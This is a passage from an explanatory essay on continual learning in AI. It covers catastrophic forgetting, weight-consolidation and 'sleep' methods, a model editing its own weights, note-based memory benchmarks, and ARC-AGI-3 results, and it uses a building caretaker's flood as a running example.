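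If models did as well as people without a hint, the claim that they can only complete analogies given to them would be wrong. If they did badly until they got the general reminder, the problem would be easy to fix, because a harness could add that reminder before every important decision. That result would support the extension view. If they improved only when told which earlier case was relevant, they would be failing to find it themselves. Further training might still fix that, but there would be a stronger argument for a different way of storing and finding past experience. For example, a night desk with that weakness could have a full record of the school's heating and still close only one valve.

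## Storing new experience in the network's weights

When a second pipe burst, the caretaker closed the right pair of valves and still knew how to run the boiler. If developers trained a network on the first flood so that it would remember the valves, it might get worse at running the boiler, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

### How a new lesson overwrites an old one

A network with only two weights can forget in this way. Suppose x₁ is 1 when the water pressure is low, and x₂ is 1 when the boiler's warning light is on. The network calculates

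output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where an output of 1 means "add water to the boiler" and 0 means "don't". Both weights start at 0. The first lesson is that low pressure with the light on calls for an output of 1. Both inputs are active, so training raises both weights equally until each reaches 0.5.

The second lesson is about a leak. The pressure is low but the light is off, and the right output is 0. The network outputs 0.5, so training corrects it. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step changes a weight by −0.5 × error × input.

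| Training steps on the leak | w₁ | w₂ | Output for the leak (should be 0) | Output for the boiler (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Many | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training on the leak has returned w₁ to 0, its value before the boiler lesson. The other weight can't make up for this, because its input is 0 throughout the second lesson. The network could have stored both lessons, since weights of 0 and 1 would get both cases exactly right, but the leak examples contained no information about the boiler.

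Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1, and then sums that include a 2. By the time it had learned the second set, it had lost nearly all of the first. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the problem is just as hard to avoid in modern language models.

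### A fast store that teaches a slow one

People forget too, but a child who learns to add 2 doesn't suddenly lose the ability to add 1. McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly offered an explanation in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995). The hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, in patterns that overlap very little. It later replays these experiences to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new experiences.

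They illustrated this with a network that had already learned facts about animals and plants. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it began to get other animals wrong. When they mixed the penguin with the older examples, it learned about the penguin more slowly but retained the earlier facts. Slow learning therefore allows the neocortex to find what many experiences have in common without overreacting to one of them. The theory also helps explain why people with damage to the hippocampus can lose the ability to form new memories but keep much of their older knowledge.

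Engineers call the same remedy replay. If training alternates between the boiler and the leak, the two weights in the example settle at 0 and 1, and the network gets both right. But replay needs the old examples, or good substitutes, and the computing power to train on them again. A language model's old examples run to trillions of tokens, so developers can replay only a sample, which may leave out skills that people rarely use.

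IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists two alternatives to replay: limiting how far important weights can move, and adding new weights for new skills. The best-known method of the first kind is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). It adds a penalty to the loss:

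total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old task's predictions are to that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Weights that the old task hardly used can change freely, while important ones are pulled back towards their old values. Training no longer needs the old examples, only the old weights and their importance.

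In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally for the boiler. If F and λ are 1 and the loss on the leak is half the squared error, training stops with w₁ at 0.25 and w₂ at 0.5. The output is then 0.25 for the leak and 0.75 for the boiler, so both are partly wrong. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁. With a penalty that covered every pair of weights, training would get both outputs exactly right here, but a network with a billion weights has about 500 million billion pairs.

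### When a network stops being able to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

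This failure was separate from catastrophic forgetting, because the researchers scored the network only on the task it had just trained on. One cause was that more and more of its units stopped responding to any input. The weights leading out of a unit stuck at 0 don't change, as in Marcus's experiment with even numbers. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random starting values.

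Protecting old weights to prevent forgetting leaves fewer of them free for new tasks, while resetting units to restore the network's ability to learn risks erasing something it will need later. A night desk that learned from every shift for ten years would have to retain what it had learned and still be able to learn more. The networks in these experiments were much smaller than today's language models, so the results don't show how soon a language model would have the same problems.

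### Memory at several speeds

Google's approach began with Nested Learning. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems, one inside another. In an ordinary language model, the attention layers, which look back over the context, take in every new token but lose everything when the context ends, while the other main layers hold what the model learned in training and never change after release.

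Nested Learning adds blocks of weights between these extremes, in a design called a continuum memory system. Each block adds up its corrections over a fixed number of tokens, then applies them all at once. If the first block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the first changes ten times as often. One strange night at the flats could have a large effect on the faster block, while the slower block would change mainly in response to events that kept happening.

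The researchers built this into a model called Hope. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports that they tested versions with 340 million to 1.3 billion weights, and that the largest slightly outperformed a standard transformer. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, said the results did not resolve the problem of forgetting. Google's researchers have since made a similar point, writing that Hope postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights.

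### What happens when the model sleeps

Their next proposal lets the model use more weights as it learns. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divide a model's life into waking and sleeping instead of training and use. While it is awake, the model takes in text, and its fast blocks update as they do in Hope. It goes to sleep just before a fast block is due for an update that could overwrite what the block holds. It then stops taking in new material, and the software goes through these steps:

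1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small group of unused weights, called an expert, to the next slower block.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it was before the update. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert, but has lost the temporary experts that the fast block had built up.
4. It trains the new expert, and nothing else, until the student behaves like the teacher.
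5. It applies the update, clears the fast block's temporary experts for reuse and switches the new expert on.

Each expert adds few weights because it consists of two thin tables of numbers instead of one large square one. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a full table would have about 16.8 million weights, while two tables 16 numbers wide would together have 131,072.

Behrouz and colleagues call the training in step 4 knowledge seeding. The student writes some text, and the teacher's probabilities show how likely the teacher would have been to write each token. The student also continues passages that the teacher wrote and earns a reward of

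reward = γ × (1 if the meaning matches, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × closeness of wording.

Closeness is 1 minus the share of tokens that would have to change, or 0 if too many would. If the student's 20-token continuation has the right meaning but needs 4 changes, its closeness is 0.8. With γ at 0.5, its reward is 0.9.

This applies the 1995 theory, with a fast store training a slow one. The new expert also protects old knowledge in a way that replay alone doesn't. In the two-weight example, this would mean leaving both weights at 0.5 and adding a third weight of −0.5 that is active only during a leak. The leak output would be 0 and the boiler output would stay at 1. But this works only if the model can tell which situation it is in, and so which expert to use, and if it doesn't run out of unused weights.

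After consolidation, the model enters a second stage, called dreaming, in which it writes its own practice material. It reads a passage and writes several texts based on it. During this writing, each block also uses one randomly chosen expert to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each kept text and rewards the model for the texts that improve a copy's score on a task. This stage builds on SEAL, an MIT method. According to MIT News, a model using SEAL writes its own training data and works out how best to learn from it.

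Dreaming therefore needs a task that can be scored. To learn about the valves this way, the night desk would need questions about them and a way to check its answers. If it misunderstood the flood and then wrote both the questions and the checks itself, its training could reinforce the misunderstanding.

### What the sleeping models remembered

Behrouz and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see.

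| Method | One passage | 200 passages, learned together |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, which suggests that the model benefited more from restating and practising the facts than from having new weights to store them in. Sleep beat SEAL by only two or three points, and even the best version got more than half the questions wrong. The model trained on all 200 passages in a single run, so this test doesn't show whether it would keep the first passage while learning the 200th.

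A translation test came closer to the caretaker's situation. The model learned two languages that were not in its pretraining data, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained, while the version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary further training caused so much forgetting that the model did worse than the context-only version on at least one language. This is good evidence that consolidation reduces forgetting, but the test covered only two tasks, and the caretaker would learn hundreds of things in a year at the flats.

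The method also did better than elastic weight consolidation at sorting text into categories that arrived in stages. It solved 80% of a set of ARC puzzles, compared with SEAL's 72.5%. That test used a model with a billion weights and only eight held-out puzzles, after the researchers had filtered out tasks that models couldn't solve under standard settings. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is a gain in skill and provides little evidence about whether the model can remember events.

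Search Engine Journal's coverage of Google's October 2026 post about the method notes that nobody outside the team had replicated the results and that Google did not say how much computing a night's sleep takes. The new facts also came from documents that stated them outright, not from conversations or from anything the model had done. The caretaker had to work out her lesson herself, from a valve that did nothing.

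The results don't clearly favour one view of deep learning. The researchers started from existing open language models, so supporters of the extension view can treat sleep as an addition to them. But blocks that learn at different speeds also change the architecture, and Dupoux and colleagues too want a system that learns from replayed and imagined experience.

In other designs, "sleep" refers to something more temporary. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a model goes over its context several times before discarding it and keeps the result in fast-changing weights. This helped it reason about text no longer in its context. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that experiments on artificial data left it unclear whether this kind of sleep would help models trained on ordinary web text adapt to something new.

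### A model that repaired itself

In the sleep framework, training still changes the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model change its weights by writing code. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice problems in mathematics. The model could run Python, inspect its internal activity and test each change against the original model, but the software blocked all ordinary training.

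The researchers report eight sessions in which the software checked the model's edit on separate practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In five sessions the model withdrew its edit or never settled on one. The other three edits raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first gain could easily be luck, but the other two are far too large to be luck, even allowing for eight attempts. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

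The best edit changed all 48 of the model's layers that keep a running summary of the text so far. In each one, the model added 0.5 to a setting that affects how fast the summary fades. Afterwards, fewer of its answers reached the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model stopped and answered.

This is why the result counts as repairing a skill rather than remembering an experience. The model could already do much of the mathematics. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 96% of the answers it finished were correct, but it left about four in five unfinished. The edit helped it stop. Adding the same number in 48 layers can't record which problems the model practised. To show memory of experience, the model would have to store a new fact in its weights, such as the layout of the pipes, and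 still be able to use it after its notes and context were gone.

Fan and colleagues' other experiment was also a repair. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with noise, and the copy's score on the mathematics problems fell to 0%. The undamaged model, examining only the copy, found the damaged table and reduced its extreme values. The copy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the original. It would have reached 55.0% if the model had changed only the damaged table, but the model also reduced values in 19 undamaged ones. Versions of the model with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves when they tried to edit their own weights, and one with 2 billion made no edit.

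The ability to diagnose a fault, test a change and reject it if it does harm could still help with continual learning, because a model might detect and undo a badly stored lesson. But the 490 problems were all mathematics, so the study can't show whether the best edit damaged the model's other abilities. It also covers only one family of models.

### Why released models stay frozen

None of these experiments used a leading commercial model. Behrouz and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and they describe language models in general as "largely static" after release. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* complains that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, which is what their models encounter in use. According to Search Engine Journal, Google hasn't said whether any of its products will use sleep. Anthropic also calls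 one of its processes dreaming, but according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude uses it to correct and organise its notes between sessions. These accounts give no sign that any released frontier model updates its weights from use, though a company could do so without announcing it.

Companies have reasons for caution besides forgetting. Goodhart told IBM that people trust today's models partly because fixed weights mean what worked yesterday should work today. A wrong lesson is also harder to remove from weights than from a file. If the night desk wrote down the wrong pair of valves, the owner could delete the line, but researchers still don't know how to remove a single fact from a network's weights without affecting others.

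Another problem is that millions of people share one set of weights. The layout of the pipes is useful in one building but could be harmful in another, and the patient's dialysis is private. A company could give each customer a small private expert like the ones the sleep framework adds, but it would then have to check thousands of slightly different models, each of which might have changed overnight.

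## Using notes, retrieval and long context as memory

Most AI products that seem to remember their users save text rather than change the model's weights. Claude, for example, keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. Transformer compares this with the film *Memento*, whose main character can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. Still, a person with good notes can do a lot. If saved text could replace learning in the weights, catastrophic forgetting would matter much less for general AI.

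### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that today's models don't improve at a job the way an employee does. He grants that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but its abilities then stay the same, while an employee builds up context, examines her own failures and picks up small efficiencies with practice. In his experience, rewriting the model's instructions helps a little, but far less than this kind of learning.

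His example is learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, listening and adjusting, and a long written summary of what earlier pupils had worked out would be a poor substitute. He accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he has rewritten those paragraphs and explained why. The improvement is lost when the session ends. He expects saving a summary to work badly except in programming, where most of the relevant knowledge is already text. Even in programming, Claude Code has undone improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for them.

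Amodei replied in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that scaling up current systems, without any special method, will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Transformer reports all three views.

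The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. Lambert cares about the result, so a system that worked entirely from notes would satisfy him if it improved the way a person does. Patel argues that notes can't produce that result, a claim researchers can test.

### How a lesson gets lost

Suppose the night desk closes valve A, then valve B as well, and learns that a leak on the loop requires closing both. A month later, a tenant reports a damp wall on the third floor, and the desk needs to recall that lesson.

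The simplest method is to keep everything in the context window, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. But the text from a busy month may not fit, and then the harness must cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Even when everything fits, a model may overlook one line about valves among thousands about parcels and lost keys.

With a notepad, the model writes its own notes and the harness shows them to it at every step. The notes are short, so the lesson stays in view. But the model has to decide what to write before it knows what it will need. It might write "valve A is broken", which is wrong, or "close both valves" without the reason, which wouldn't help in a building with three valves. It also keeps revising the notes and may later drop the lesson.

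A third method automates the work. Software extracts what look like lasting facts from each step and stores them as separate entries. Later it searches the store and gives the model only the closest matches. A common way to find them is to turn the current situation and each entry into lists of numbers, q and m, that represent their meaning, and calculate

similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for damp walls and one for valves. The tenant's report is (1, 0). An old entry about repainting a wall after condensation is (0.9, 0.1) and scores 0.99, while the lesson about the valves is (0.1, 0.9) and scores 0.11. Real systems use far more numbers, but they can make the same mistake. If the store has ten entries about damp walls and the software retrieves ten,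 the model never sees the lesson. It would do better to search again once it had started thinking about valves.

| Stage | Full context | Notepad | Extraction and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Keeps everything | Model may leave the lesson out or get it wrong | Software may keep the outcome and drop the reason |
| Keeping | Harness may cut or summarise old text | Model may delete it in a revision | A newer entry may replace it |
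| Finding | Model may overlook it in a long text | Always in view | Other entries may score higher |
| Using | Model may see it and not apply it | Same risk | Same risk |

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which mainly proposes how to build and test such systems, describes four gates a lesson must pass. The system must preserve the lesson, access it and use it, and using it must improve the outcome. If a lesson passed each gate 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would help only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Testing only whether the model can recall the lesson checks just the first two gates.

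### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process of turning experience into better results. Each of its six tasks is a long series of problems that share something a system could discover only by working through them. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each task.

| Task | Length | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
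| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Fixing bugs | 19 bugs in two code libraries | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Forecasting survival from a fictional disease | 20 rounds of data from five studies | Which traits matter across all the studies |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean |
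| Playing poker | 120 hands | How each of three opponents plays |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How demand grows for each kind of product |

Some of the tasks change partway through. After question 20, for example, the database gets a new price column but the old prices stay in place, so a system that relies on its earlier notes will give outdated answers.

A strong model can score well without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

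gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with memory and 8.20 without. It gained 13.85 of the 31.80 points it could have gained, or about 44%. The table gives the average gain over all six tasks. Mem0, an extraction and retrieval system, fetched ten entries at a time. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, summarise their context as it fills up.

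| Memory | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | – | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – | – |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | – | – |

Elaborate memory systems didn't beat plain context overall. ACE cost the most, at about $63 for a full run, and had one of the smallest gains. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, gained 16.4% with full context for under $8.

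Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems is a little too strong. Mem0 tied with full context on the one model tested with both, and the notepad scored slightly higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. The best method also depended on the task, with the notepad showing the highest gain on sales forecasts, Claude Code on the database and Mem0 on bug fixing.

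With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad's average is 7.2 points below that of full context, and poker accounts for about 4.6 of those points. The model won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes. A few lucky hands may be enough to produce a note like the caretaker's "valve A is broken", and the model then bases every later decision on it.

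Two of the failures the researchers describe happened at different stages. In the sales task, a system treated its estimate of demand for a bed in New York as too high after one round and forecast flat sales for five years. A round later it treated the estimate as too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year, letting the newest result outweigh everything before it. In the disease task, a system had relevant evidence from earlier studies on record when it reached its fifteenth, but didn't use it. It treated 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them.

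A large gain can also be misleading. On the disease task, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of any system but the largest gain, because it did even worse without its notes.

The best average gain was about a quarter of what was possible. This is real learning from experience, without any change to the weights. The gap between this and human performance is harder to judge, because the paper gives no human scores and nobody could reach 100%. A perfect score on the database task would require answering every question, including the first, without any exploratory queries. The researchers also didn't test methods that change the weights, such as the sleep framework or a model that edits itself, so the benchmark only compares kinds of external memory with one another. The longest series has 120 short problems, far fewer than an employee faces in a year.

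### Continual Learning Exam

A later benchmark tested newer models on longer work. For *Continual Learning Exam*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) had more than 50 professionals write 120 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has five levels, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The system first lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and finally writes up the faults for customers.

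The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, keeping the models' weights fixed. The harness could carry notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next. In the first trial, a system had one attempt at each level. In the second, a system that failed was told which broad part of the marking scheme it had failed on and could revise its work once.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, with feedback | All five levels passed, with feedback |
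|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |

The scores look low partly because the exam counts levels a system never reached as failures. A system that fails level 1, for example, also fails the other four. With feedback, Opus 5 reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, or 76% of those it reached. A system with no memory and a 70% chance of passing each level it reached would score about 39%.

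Later levels are also harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A system must satisfy every item on a level's checklist, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. If a system had a 99% chance of satisfying each item, its chance of passing would fall from 83% to 69%. Longer checklists also give marking errors more chances to change the result. The AI marker agreed with people on 96.9% of single items, but the paper doesn't give the agreement rate for whole levels.

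The exam measures how well systems do long, exacting work in which earlier results matter, and today's best systems still fail most of these tasks before reaching the end. It doesn't measure how much they learned, because the improvement in the second trial combines the effect of feedback with the effect of a second try. Zhao and colleagues say that isolating the knowledge carried between tasks would take a matched run in which the harness's memory is cleared before each new task. Continual Learning Bench centres on this comparison, but nobody seems to have published it for these newer models.

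The harness made a large difference. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels with feedback, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Better memory could be the reason, but Hermes-Agent also used nearly twice as much text, and context management affects scores on ARC-AGI-3 as well. A newer model didn't always help. In both trials, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same harness.

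### What a playbook can't hold

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares notes with training on the same experience, which neither benchmark does. Most of its experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of its eight methods, ACE and GEPA, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Most of the other methods train the weights by imitation or reinforcement learning.

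In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. GEPA quickly raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Rewriting instructions for a new subject can therefore cause something like catastrophic forgetting, because it may delete what the old subject needed. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects. SDFT is a form of training that pulls the model towards its own earlier answers while it learns new ones.

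The second experiment used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT had been the most dependable method for skills, but its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning picked up some of the changed facts without that loss.

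The experiment is weak evidence against notes, because none of the eight methods could search a store of documents. A model that could open the current article would have little need to store hundreds of new facts in its instructions or its weights. For facts, the results mostly support using a searchable database.

The third experiment is a better test of learning knowledge that can't be looked up. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report contains very little information about this, so the model had to accumulate many faint cues. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, although by then few later years were left to test. GEPA and ACE got worse on later years. GEPA had filled its instructions with general advice about reading accounts, which is roughly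 what people produce when they try to write down an intuition.

Notes did help with explicit procedures. In a simulated Gmail account, a larger Qwen model had to complete chains of dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the small model's success on the same chains from zero to 40.0%. Both almost always failed once the chains reached ten steps.

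The dividing line therefore seems to be whether something can be put into words. Some skills can, such as "Rename the label before you apply it." But these results all come from small models answering mostly without extended reasoning. A stronger model might write better notes and get more out of them, and the paper warns that its comparisons may not hold for larger models.

### Facts, events and skills

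Notes already work well in principle for storing facts, and they are easier to correct than a model's weights. Keeping them consistent is harder. If a plumber converts the loop to a single supply, the instruction "close both valves" is out of date, and so is every plan that relied on it, even one that mentions only how long the patient's water will be off. A model may retrieve the plumber's report and still follow the old plan.

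Storing events in full is easy and preserves details whose importance nobody recognised at the time, whereas writing a summary requires guessing which details will matter. This may be one reason why plain context did so well in Continual Learning Bench. The difficulty comes later, in searching the desk's records for the one relevant night among a thousand. This is the problem of finding an analogy without a hint, and it gets harder as the store grows.

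Patel's argument is strongest for skills. The desk can write down the order in which to close the valves, but it may be unable to describe the sound of a bad leak. It could store recordings and compare each new sound with them, which is closer to practice than a written summary. It is an open question whether a model with fixed weights can get as good this way as one that trains on the recordings.

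Researchers could answer this question by inventing a building and running it in simulation for several months. Some copies of a leading model would start afresh each day, others would keep their own notes and records, and a third group would keep notes and also train on each day's events. Another group would get notes of the same length from a different building, to check that any benefit came from the content and not just from having more to read. Newly recruited people would do the same job with a notebook. The work would include facts that change, old incidents that become relevant without warning, and leaks that whoever is at the desk has to judge by ear.

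Notes would be enough if the copies that only kept notes improved as much as the recruits, finished at a similar level, and did as well as the copies that also trained, on both the sounds and the valves. If the trained copies did better only on the sounds, Patel would be right about the saxophone, but a system with good notes could still do most of the caretaker's job.

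## Using all three abilities in unfamiliar environments

A system can do well on separate tests of goals, imagination and memory and still mishandle the flood, because each test supplies information that the system would otherwise need the other two abilities to get. A test of goal arbitration describes the options and their likely results. A test of prediction specifies the action whose result the system must predict. In a memory test, the question itself is a hint that the notes contain something relevant. The night desk gets no such hints. While weighing the patient against the wiring, it has to notice that the choice depends on the layout of the pipes, recall what happened when it closed one valve, and work out what closing two would do.

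Mistakes also spread from one ability to another. If the desk has wrongly noted that valve A is broken, it will rule out the pair of valves that would have stopped the leak and kept the fourth floor supplied. It will then believe it must either cut off the patient or let the building flood. An observer would see the desk choose badly between two goals, although the cause was an error in its notes.

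### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires a player to use several of these abilities at once. It consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, identify a goal and plan how to reach it.

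In a hypothetical game, touching a blue tile makes a wall disappear on the other side of the screen. The player has to notice the connection, guess that the gap leads to an exit, and remember on the next level that blue tiles remove walls. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine the mechanisms from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

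The games test imagination more thoroughly than the other two abilities. The player needs to remember what it learns only until the game ends. It has to find a goal, but never has to balance that goal against a conflicting one. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence of how a system would treat the dialysis patient.

### Scoring by the number of moves

For each level that a system completes, its score is

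(actions in the human baseline / actions the system took)².

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Beating the baseline earns only a small bonus. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. If a system matched the baseline on the first two levels, took twice as many actions on the third and then got stuck, it would score

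(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%.

Every exploratory key press counts as an action, so the formula rewards working out the rules from few observations. Reasoning between moves doesn't count, however long it takes.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games, with ten people on each. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, excluding anyone who got stuck. Matching it is harder than matching the average adult, whom Burnell and colleagues would use for comparison.

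### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation attributed Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning, and The Decoder reported that the model had translated some games into algebra.

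According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's two September scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from harnesses that differ in how much of its earlier thinking the model can use on its next move. If Astra works out in its private reasoning that blue tiles open walls, the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, discards that reasoning before the next move, so the conclusion is lost unless Astra put it in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the older part, instead of cutting it off, when the record gets too long.

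| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. A plausible explanation is that without private reasoning it had to reason in its visible reply, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

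Astra needed the right harness to reach 99.9%, but the harness doesn't explain the whole gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that many reports compared the two scores although the models had used different harnesses, but its headline goes too far. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol much the same help. Sol's best official score was 13.3%, on the easier public games, and even tripling that gives only about 40%.

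ARC Prize told The Decoder in July that its scores use a standard set-up to make comparisons between models fair. It now reports both figures, but maintains that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the volunteers could also remember their thoughts between moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

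### What the games settle

Astra's result is strong evidence that a language model can model an unfamiliar environment and plan within it. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after the systems could finish the games, but it now says that they generally play as efficiently as humans once they understand the rules.

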